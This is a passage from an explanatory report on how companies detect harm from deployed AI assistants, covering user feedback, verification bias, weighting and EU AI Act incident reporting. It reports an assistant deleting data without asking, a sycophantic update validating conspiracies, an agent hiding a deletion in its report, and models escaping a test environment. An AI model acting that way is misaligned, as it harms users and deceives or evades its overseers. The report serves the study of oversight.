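| Share noticed (n) | 40% | 20% |
| Share of noticed harms reported (r) | 10% | 10% |
| Reports | 40 | 40 |

Both changes can have the same cause, because errors last longer when users stop catching them.

The average for n can also hide differences between kinds of harm. Suppose that 900 harms are immediate and users notice half of them, while 100 are delayed and users trace 5% of those back to the assistant. If users report a tenth of what they notice, the company will receive an average of 45 reports of immediate harm and 0.5 reports of delayed harm. Delayed harms make up 10% of the total but about 1% of the reports.

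The share reported may also vary between people. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that the same reply can harm one user and not another from the same demographic group, because they read it differently. Cha adds that current systems give users few ways to explain such a harm. Cha does not measure this, but if the argument is right, silence from a thousand users is poor evidence that the one who complained was mistaken.

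The equation also leaves out complaints that involve no harm, which can raise the count. A company can't work out H from the count alone. It needs a separate estimate of the share of harms that users notice and report, for example from a random sample of interactions.

### Searching for a worsening mood

Some users never report a problem, but their messages become more irritated or discouraged. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for this in stored ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. Judge models find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change. Each diagnosis explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. The models then group similar diagnoses to find recurring problems.

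Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Sheahan gives neither the underlying rates nor a margin of error. Searching only these conversations finds breaches more efficiently but can still miss most of them. If mood worsened in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of the breaches.

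The method is most useful where the user knows something that the transcript doesn't show until later. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or including a way to recover the data. The fault became clear only when the user ran the code and reported the loss. In another conversation, ChatGPT made the same kind of offer in eight consecutive turns instead of doing the task. No single reply was a problem, but the user eventually told it to stop.

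A user may get upset even when the assistant has done nothing wrong. They may be upset because an employer just rejected them, or angry because the assistant correctly refused a dangerous request. The diagnosis step should filter out such cases, but the judge sees only the conversation that took place. If a reply was faulty and the user then became upset about something else, the judge may wrongly connect the two.

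Refusals probably caused few of the complaints in older public logs. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection, and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. The pattern could differ for an assistant that receives more dangerous requests.

OpenAI also tested the judges offline on conversations from real traffic and from people who had deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. The judges scored the severity of each problem from 0 to 7, and human experts labelled the same conversations for comparison. GPT-5 was better than the older o3 model at finding real problems while avoiding false alarms, and o3 was better than o1. The more capable judges' severity scores were also closer to the experts'.

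The test set contained a larger share of problem cases than real traffic does, so a larger share of a judge's flags would be wrong in real use. Suppose a judge catches 80% of problem conversations and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Its flags would be correct 94% of the time if half the conversations had a problem, but only 14% of the time if 1% did. The test also can't show how many breaches the method misses because they didn't worsen the user's mood.

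Users' reactions may not reveal harm to other people, as one of Sheahan's examples shows. A user asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the drafts described the user's distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. The possible victim was the recipient, who was not part of the conversation and so could not react in it.

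### When users approve of a conversation that may harm them

A user can also be pleased with a conversation that harms them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

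Transcripts rarely show a person's real values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirms an unfounded suspicion of surveillance. It has value judgement distortion potential if the user hands moral judgements to Claude, and action distortion potential if the user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as writing every message to a partner.

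A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard for a four-level scale, because "mild" and "moderate" count as close, but the difference between them decides whether many of the study's totals include a conversation.

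Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases of all three kinds together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those about software development.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to mention it.

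Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate dataset of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps this feedback for longer than ordinary conversations. For all three kinds of potential, interactions rated moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the dataset as a whole.

Ratings were also above the baseline when the transcript showed that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below it when users had made judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their values, probably because the signs of these harms often include regret. Users therefore seem to rate conversations poorly when they recognise the harm, but may rate them well when they still hold the false belief, which is a problem for any company that trains its models on ratings. The comparison doesn't prove that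 users liked the distortion, since each rating covers a whole conversation and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a more careful one.

The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, particularly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. It also occurred within the highest-risk subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain it. Several other explanations remain:

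- **Different raters:** As models improve, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about basic errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rated interactions have disempowerment potential and 4,000 are complaints about basic errors. If those complaints halve, the same 500 interactions rise from 5% of the total to 6.25%.
- **More trust:** Users may have become more willing to disclose personal difficulties or ask for advice about them. Risky conversations would then become more common even if Claude responded to each request as before.
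- **Different models:** The newer models may have been more likely to confirm users' beliefs or make decisions for them. But the rise took several months and wasn't a sudden jump at release, so new models alone are unlikely to account for all of it.

The data can't show how much each of these contributed. The sample of 1.5 million conversations doesn't help, because it covers only one week.

### What corrections and rephrasing add

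Corrections can give a monitor more specific information than ratings or mood, but they are harder to count than they might seem. Liu and colleagues divide negative feedback into four types: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In 34 WildChat conversations they labelled by hand, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained some feedback. Positive feedback was rare across their labelled data.

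The definition is broad, however, and includes a request to label an axis on a chart, which may be a normal next step. Rephrasing is also ambiguous, because the user may be correcting a misunderstanding or improving a request that was unclear to begin with. Automated counts add errors. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked had none.

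*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether feedback helps models fix errors that they would otherwise miss. A model planted four kinds of error, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail, in answers to 500 difficult questions, which produced 2,000 faulty answers. Another model then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with a simulated user's correction and once without. A judge model that was given the error checked whether each new version had fixed it.

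The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. They tried to exclude feedback that expressed personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Their filter kept only 48% of the negative feedback, so a monitor that counted every complaint as a faulty output could badly overcount failures.

| Model and type of error | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
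|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | Under half | About four-fifths |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, because human reviewers mostly agreed with the judge on the planted errors but only weakly on the real conversations (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a smaller test with planted errors, simply telling the model that its answer was wrong raised the share of errors it fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

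A judge model often failed to recognise these corrections when it couldn't see the feedback. The researchers selected pairs of answers in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. When the answers came from Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the corrected one in 55% of pairs with planted errors and 34% of pairs from real conversations. In the rest, it preferred the uncorrected answer or called a tie.

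The judge more often missed a correction when a model of similar ability would struggle to fix the error alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged answer pairs written by the weaker Qwen3-8B, it chose the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could fix without help, but 72% for errors it could fix only with feedback. A company that relies on judge models alone may therefore miss the faults its models are worst at recognising. Giving the judge the user's correction should help by showing it what to check.

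Liu and colleagues found less benefit from feedback. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints, using either the user's feedback or only the original request. A reward model, which rates answers for quality, scored the version written with feedback higher in 19% of LMSYS comparisons when its input included only the original request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute such results to scoring models that fail to recognise genuine corrections. That can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was still only 48% when the input also included the feedback.

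The difference may come partly from the feedback itself. In the planted-error test, every correction pointed to a real error, whereas real users may be mistaken, vague or asking for something new. Liu and colleagues also found that users sometimes praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. Feedback is therefore strong evidence of a fault when it identifies an error that someone can check, and much weaker evidence when it expresses only approval or dissatisfaction.

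### How supervision changes with experience

People who use AI agents can react before a task is finished, by rejecting an action or interrupting the agent. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest that users supervise it differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the text of Anthropic's study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

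This change in habits can alter a failure log even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent attempts 100 faulty actions. New users reject 50 of them when the agent asks for approval and interrupt another 10. Experienced users reject 15 and interrupt 25. Rejections fall by 70% while interruptions more than double, so the trend a team sees depends on which one it tracks. Visible failures fall from 60 to 40, although the agent still attempts 100 faulty actions. Experienced users are also the ones who chose to stay, so they may differ from new users in ways unrelated to practice.

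Frequent objections don't guarantee that users catch the important problems, and similar rates of objection can accompany very different rates of hidden problems. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding-agent sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. But a security scanner found that code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. The two groups may have worked on different kinds of project, so delegation may not have caused the extra vulnerabilities.

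*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about all code.

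Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments suggests habituation, with reviewers inspecting the code less closely after repeated good experiences. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and they did not measure code quality. If quality stayed the same, the number of faults recorded through change requests roughly halved even though the agents had not improved.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty in *Looks Fine to Me* by planting the defects themselves. In a laboratory experiment, they gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. They warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks that had one (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants didn't fix it, they rated their confidence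 in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

A recent failure may make people more alert, but the effect may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds outside the laboratory, one obvious failure could produce a burst of reports about faults that users would otherwise have missed. Skill in the programming language was linked to success in finding the hidden defects, but experience with AI agents was not.

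Users who carefully review an agent's output may not review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An agent might read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the code it submits. The survey relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so it can't show how many harmful actions they approved.

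### What staying and leaving can reveal

Continued use may mean an assistant is helpful, but it may also be a symptom of harm. Sharma and colleagues describe users who consulted Claude compulsively, became distressed about message limits and came back after saying they would manage alone. If satisfaction were measured only by return visits, these users would rank among the most satisfied.

A user's departure is just as ambiguous, because people leave when they have what they need as well as when they give up. Departures also change who is left to complain. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. It often fails 200 of them, who each complain once a week, while the other 800 each complain once every ten weeks. The company receives 280 complaints a week. If 100 of the 200 leave, complaints fall to 180 a week, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

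| Reaction | Harms or faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Harms that the user recognises and dislikes | False beliefs that the user welcomes |
| Correction | Specific errors that the user can identify | Errors that the user lacks the knowledge or time to check |
| Rephrasing | Possible misunderstandings of a request | Convincing wrong answers, which give no reason to ask again |
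| Worsening mood | Distress and repeated failures during a conversation | Harms that are pleasant, delayed or suffered by someone else |
| Rejecting or interrupting an agent | Faulty actions that the user sees in time | Actions that the user approves without checking |
| Continued use | Possible dependence, when there are also signs of distress | Harms that the user hasn't noticed or connected with the assistant |
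| Departure | A possible loss of trust, if the company finds out why the user left | Harms to people who stay, or who leave without explaining |

The tenant might have stopped using the assistant by the time the landlord claimed the missing rent, and the company could not have distinguished her from a satisfied customer who stopped because they had finished moving house.

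## Which harms are recorded, and which are missed?

A company can review a conversation only if it kept a record and has permission to read it. The tenant may have turned off the setting that lets the company analyse her chats, or deleted the chat after sending the letter. Even a complete transcript wouldn't include the landlord's claim, which came by post weeks later.

The company can estimate how much harm its unreviewed records contain by checking a random sample of them. To estimate harm it never recorded, it has to rely on outside reports or assumptions.

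### How records disappear

The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 harmful interactions with an assistant. Each row shows how many of the remaining harms go unrecorded for a particular reason.

| Reason | Harms lost | Harms left |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't monitor the product, for example because a business customer's contract forbids it | 150 | 850 |
| The user hasn't given permission for analysis | 170 | 680 |
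| The user deleted the conversation, or the storage period ended | 80 | 600 |
| The log doesn't show what a tool did | 150 | 450 |
| The user stopped using the assistant before mentioning the harm | 100 | 350 |
| The harm happened elsewhere, and the user never mentioned it | 200 | 150 |

A reviewer who read the whole log would recognise 150 of the 1,000 harms. The transcript is still available for the harms in the last two rows, so the reviewer might mark a reply as faulty without knowing that it hurt anyone.

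Missing tool traces matter most for agents. An agent may report that it tidied a folder when it also deleted the user's tax records, and only the trace would show the deletion. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* warns that current agents' memory systems may not let investigators trace an incident, and that companies can't always monitor the material users supply. The challenges Rao and colleagues list include logging across distributed infrastructure and a lack of shared information about incidents. For example, if a bank builds its help desk on another company's model, the bank may have the complaints while the developer has the model's logs.

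Missing conversations also distort the measured rate of harm when harmful ones disappear more often than others. Suppose 2% of conversations are harmful, and users delete 40% of those but 10% of the rest. Harm then appears in 1.3% of the stored conversations, so even a perfect review of all of them would underestimate the rate by a third.

Automated detectors miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. These incidents were problems with running the services, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm to users goes undetected.

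### When a flag decides who gets checked

No company can have people read millions of conversations, so reviewers usually concentrate on those that a detector has flagged. This causes what medical researchers call verification bias, the distortion that arises when a test's result affects who receives the definitive check. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer-screening programme in which the definitive check is a biopsy.

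| Scan result | Patients | Patients who had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only 10% of patients with normal scans had a biopsy, compared with 75% of those with abnormal scans, so this figure leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed.

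Begg and Greenes (1983) proposed a correction that assumes patients with the same scan result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans would have it. One in eight biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which suggests 50 cases among the 400 patients with normal scans. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, which lowers its estimated sensitivity to 57%.

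The bias does not affect every measure. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) points out that the share of positive results that are correct needs no correction if the test result alone determined who got the definitive check. A company that reviews a random selection of its flags can therefore learn how often a flag is right, but not how much harm the detector misses.

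The correction fails if something else affected who was checked. A doctor might order a biopsy after a normal scan because of the patient's family history, and cancer would then be more common among the checked patients than among the rest. Reviewers would create the same problem if they opened unflagged conversations whenever a user sounded upset. De Groot and colleagues note that the available data can't test this assumption, because it concerns information that nobody recorded. If a company uses several detectors, it has to account for all their results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the Begg and Greenes correction for three screening tests.

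Using a different check for each group causes a further bias. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a physical test for elbow fractures, in which patients with a positive result were due to have an X-ray and those with a negative result a telephone follow-up. Of the patients with a negative result, 181 had an X-ray anyway. A correction based on these patients lowered the estimated reliability of a negative result to below the desired 97%. A company risks the same error if experts read the flagged conversations while a judge model labels the others.

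### Correcting the count with a random sample

In an invented example, a detector flags 1,000 of 100,000 conversations. Reviewers read all the flagged conversations and find 300 harmful ones. They also read a random 990 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations and find two.

| | Conversations | Reviewed | Review probability | Harmful cases found | Weight | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
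| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 990 | 1% | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,990 | | 302 | | 500 |

The weight is one divided by the review probability, so the method is called inverse-probability weighting. In symbols,

estimated harmful conversations = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers the reviewed conversations, yᵢ is 1 if conversation i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its review probability. Each harmful unflagged conversation has a 1 in 100 chance of adding 100 to the estimate and otherwise adds nothing. On average it adds one, which is the correct amount.

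The best estimate is therefore about 500 harmful conversations, of which the detector caught 60%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two cases. An exact 95% confidence interval for the unflagged group runs from about 24 to 720 harmful conversations. The total could therefore be from about 325 to 1,020, and the detector could have caught from 29% to 93% of them.

Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in medical studies. In their screening example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also simulated a study of 5,000 patients in which only 10% received the definitive check. They scored how well the test ranked sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true score was 0.75, but five repetitions gave corrected scores from 0.55 to 0.85. The simulated study was about as precise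 as a study of 100 patients who all received the check.

The stability of a sensitivity estimate depends more on how many missed cases reviewers find than on the total number of conversations. Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer screening study that found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In a heart disease study with 32 missed cases, finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed the sensitivity of 65% by only about three percentage points.

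At the same rate, the company would find about 20 harmful conversations if it read 9,900 unflagged ones. The interval for the total would narrow to between about 420 and 610, but the company would have to review more than five times as many conversations.

The company could instead focus on conversations that the detector almost flagged. Suppose that 9,000 of the unflagged conversations have borderline scores and 90,000 have low scores, and that reviewers read 900 borderline conversations and 90 low-scoring ones. Each harmful borderline conversation they find has a weight of 10, which makes the estimate for that group steadier. But each harmful low-scoring conversation has a weight of 1,000, so finding just one would triple the original estimate of 500. Even if reviewers found none, there could still be nearly 3,000 harmful conversations in the low-scoring group. The company should choose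 this plan only if it has other good evidence that low-scoring conversations are safe.

### Repeat failures that come from closer review

Companies have good reason to monitor users more closely after a failure, since those users may need help. But closer monitoring also detects more failures, which can make one failure appear to cause another.

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users, each with a 5% chance of a failure every month, regardless of what happened before. In the first month, the company reviews a random 10% of users and finds failures for 500 of them. In the second month, it reviews those 500 users again, along with a random 10% of everyone else.

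| Result in the first month | Users | Reviewed in the second month | Failures recorded | Recorded failures per user | Estimate after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure found | 500 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 5% |
| No failure found | 99,500 | 9,950 | About 498 | 0.5% | 5% |

Dividing recorded failures by users without weighting would make a user with one failure appear ten times as likely to have another. Weighting removes the difference, because the company recorded every failure in the closely watched group but only a tenth of those elsewhere. If carry-over or difficult tasks had caused repeat failures, a difference would remain after weighting.

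The same practice can create a false trend. If users stay on the watch list once they join it, recorded failures rise from 500 in the first month to about 523 in the second and 545 in the third. This happens even though the assistant hasn't changed and the company hasn't yet restricted any accounts or retrained a model on the flags.

Weighting doesn't correct errors in the labels. A reviewer who knows a user has already experienced a failure may judge an ambiguous reply more harshly, so the company should hide that history where the reviewer doesn't need it.

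### What weighting can't recover

Weighting requires the company to know each conversation's probability of being reviewed, and the safest way is to store that probability when selecting the conversation. The company can know these probabilities without knowing how willing each user is to complain. If it reviews every conversation that drew a complaint and a random sample of the rest, each conversation's review probability depends on whether the user complained, which the company knows.

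Every group also needs some random review, including users with no previous failures and languages in which the detector rarely flags anything. If a group has no chance of review, its weight, which is one divided by its review probability, is undefined, and reviewing more conversations from other groups won't fill the gap. De Groot and colleagues describe methods that estimate missing results from similar patients, but these need some checked patients who really are similar.

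Suppose that 20% of an assistant's conversations come from users who don't permit analysis, and that a review of the rest finds harm in 0.5% of them. The overall rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the unreviewed conversations were harmful, to 20.4%, if all of them were. The data alone can't narrow this range. If an analyst assumes that unreviewed conversations are harmful at most twice as often as reviewed ones, the upper limit falls to 0.6%. The analyst should state that assumption and show how the result changes under others.

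### Reports from the people affected

Harms missing from the log may still become known if the people affected have somewhere to report them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process in which people report specific experiences with a particular AI system, an organiser combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The organiser could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity.

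Anyone the system affects can report harm, whether or not they use it. For example, loan applicants could report a bank's algorithm they never see. Their combined reports could show that financially healthy applicants from one ethnic group are often refused, a pattern no single applicant could recognise. Dai and colleagues know of no public reporting scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

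Social media arguably already records some harms informally. In April 2025, users complained online that an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had made it validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But this problem was easy to demonstrate, often funny and visible to nearly everyone. Complaints about a dull fault that affects a small group are much less likely to spread.

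One model for the proposal is VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Officials investigate events that people report more often than the baseline would predict, such as inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination. A high number of reports doesn't by itself establish that the vaccine caused the event.

Outside organisers often don't know how many people used an AI system, or for what, so they can't calculate a rate. Drug-safety analysts with the same problem often compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular side effect. In the invented figures below, 3% of reports about other assistants concern wrong medicine doses. The figures show how one assistant's comparison with that 3% could change even though its behaviour stays the same.

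| Situation | Reports about the assistant | Reports of wrong doses | Share | Ratio to other assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports as received | 400 | 40 | 10% | 3.3 |
| After the organiser removes 25 duplicate reports of wrong doses | 375 | 15 | 4% | 1.3 |
| News coverage prompts 60 more people to report wrong doses | 460 | 100 | 22% | 7.2 |
| An unrelated problem draws 1,600 more complaints | 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 0.7 |

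In the last row, a surge of other complaints hides the dose errors. An organiser who looked only at the ratio would close the case, even though the same 40 people had reported a wrong dose.

### Searching social media and the news

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) looks for new harms without waiting for formal reports. The researchers collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to select 575,000 posts about AI harms, summarise each one, and then build a classification with 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Some of these harms, such as grief after a company discontinues an AI companion or the effects of employers adopting AI too early, would be hard to see in a conversation log.

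Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as partial and noisy traces of harm. Their definition includes strong anxiety about harms that haven't happened, so a post isn't a confirmed incident. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The number of posts can also jump after an event on a platform, and one person can post about the same experience several times.

The choice of communities may exaggerate how fast concern about AI harm is growing. The researchers selected the 1,000 communities with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then looked back over 18 months. Communities that happened to discuss AI harm unusually often in those two months were more likely to be included, and their earlier figures would tend to look low. This wouldn't explain every trend, but a random selection of communities would provide better evidence of growth.

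The test of how well the model selected posts also needs the kind of weighting described above. The researchers checked 50 posts that it had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Their results imply that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harm. They reported that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, which is 35 out of 36.

But the model rejected up to nine times as many posts as it selected. Scaling each sample result up to its full group gives about 400,000 relevant posts found and 100,000 missed, or about 80% found. Because the sample contained only one missed post, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to more than 99%. The estimate would be somewhat higher if many of the 5.7 million posts were too short to be considered, because the rejected group would then be smaller.

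Incident databases rely more on public events. According to Rowe and colleagues, the OECD's monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents from international news, while the AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports from news, industry and academic sources. This difference reflects how the two collect cases and doesn't measure how much harm occurred. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, whereas the AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms and near misses. The AI Incident Database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions, so a few enthusiastic contributors could raise its total.

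Dai and colleagues point out that many entries describe the use of a technology, not a specific failure. For example, one entry describes New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Adding up such entries gives a rough count of news events, but doesn't show how often people used the systems without trouble.

| Source | Missing denominator | Possible duplicates | Possible cause of a surge | Most useful for |
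|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregated individual reports | People who used the system or were affected by it | Several reports of one event | News about a similar harm | Finding patterns in one system |
| Social media | People with comparable experiences who didn't post | Repeated posts by one person | A product change or outage | Noticing unfamiliar harms early |
| Incident databases | Uses that never made the news | Several articles about one event | Journalists looking for similar cases | Studying serious public cases |

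A company can use outside reports to decide what to search for in its log. If ten tenants report wrong notice periods, the company can review a random sample of its stored conversations about leases and estimate what share of them contain the error.

### What counts as a cause under the EU AI Act

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported when a causal link with a high-risk system is at least reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets causation as a but-for test, under which a malfunction is a cause if the harm wouldn't, or probably wouldn't, have occurred without it.

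A harm is still linked to an AI system's output when a human decision comes between them. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor then overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

The draft also limits indirect causation to intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. This leaves room for dispute about overreliance. A provider might describe a doctor's failure to check a result as an unexpected error, but if users have gradually stopped checking because the system is usually right, the provider should have expected it. Monitoring data on how often users check results could help settle the dispute.

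The but-for test works best when one output clearly leads to one harm. Suppose a diagnostic system raises the number of missed cancers from 20 to 30 per 1,000 patients, and nothing in the records shows which ten are additional. The chance that the system caused any particular one of the 30 misses is one in three. Each cancer would probably have been missed anyway, so a provider that examined cases one by one might report none of them, even though the system caused ten more. A provider that treated a one-in-three chance as a reasonable likelihood would report all 30.

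The but-for test could also miss harms that arise from interactions between systems. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to one another and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. Removing any one algorithm might not have prevented the rise, so each could fail the test.

Many harms also fall below the threshold for a serious incident. The main categories of serious incident are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. In the draft, serious harm to property means damage that makes the property unusable for its purpose. The wrong notice period passes the but-for test, but the loss of a month's rent would hardly count as serious harm to property. The tenant's case would therefore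 probably go unreported even if the assistant were a high-risk system.

The provider must generally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. None of these deadlines starts if the provider never notices the harm. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of the incident until it has informed the authorities. The draft gives changes to log files as an example of such an alteration.

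It is less clear which systems the reporting duty in Article 73 covers now. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted that summer, postponed the sections that classify high-risk systems and set the main requirements for them. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The explanation of this delay doesn't mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, provisions that the amendment didn't postpone apply from the original date. On that reading, the reporting duty is already in force, but a provider could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

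Official guidance has also been slow. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* (2025) announced draft guidance on serious incidents and invited comments until 7 November 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a legal update from the following summer, covers new guidelines on risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on serious incidents. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish separate guidance on providers' post-market monitoring plans.

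Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the draft doesn't cover that duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, suggests that companies subject to both duties may still use the draft as a reference. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, warn that future incidents may not be reportable. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

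## What happens when feedback and alerts are used to change the system?

When a company learns that its assistant has harmed someone, it usually changes the assistant. After hearing from the tenant, it might rewrite the assistant's instructions, add a warning to answers about leases, or train the next version on corrected answers. The changed assistant then handles the next month's conversations, and the ratings, complaints and alerts from those conversations guide the next change.

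This loop is slower than carry-over within a conversation, but it affects every user. It can steadily improve a product, but it can also reinforce a fault that the feedback doesn't reveal. OpenAI suspects this happened with the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

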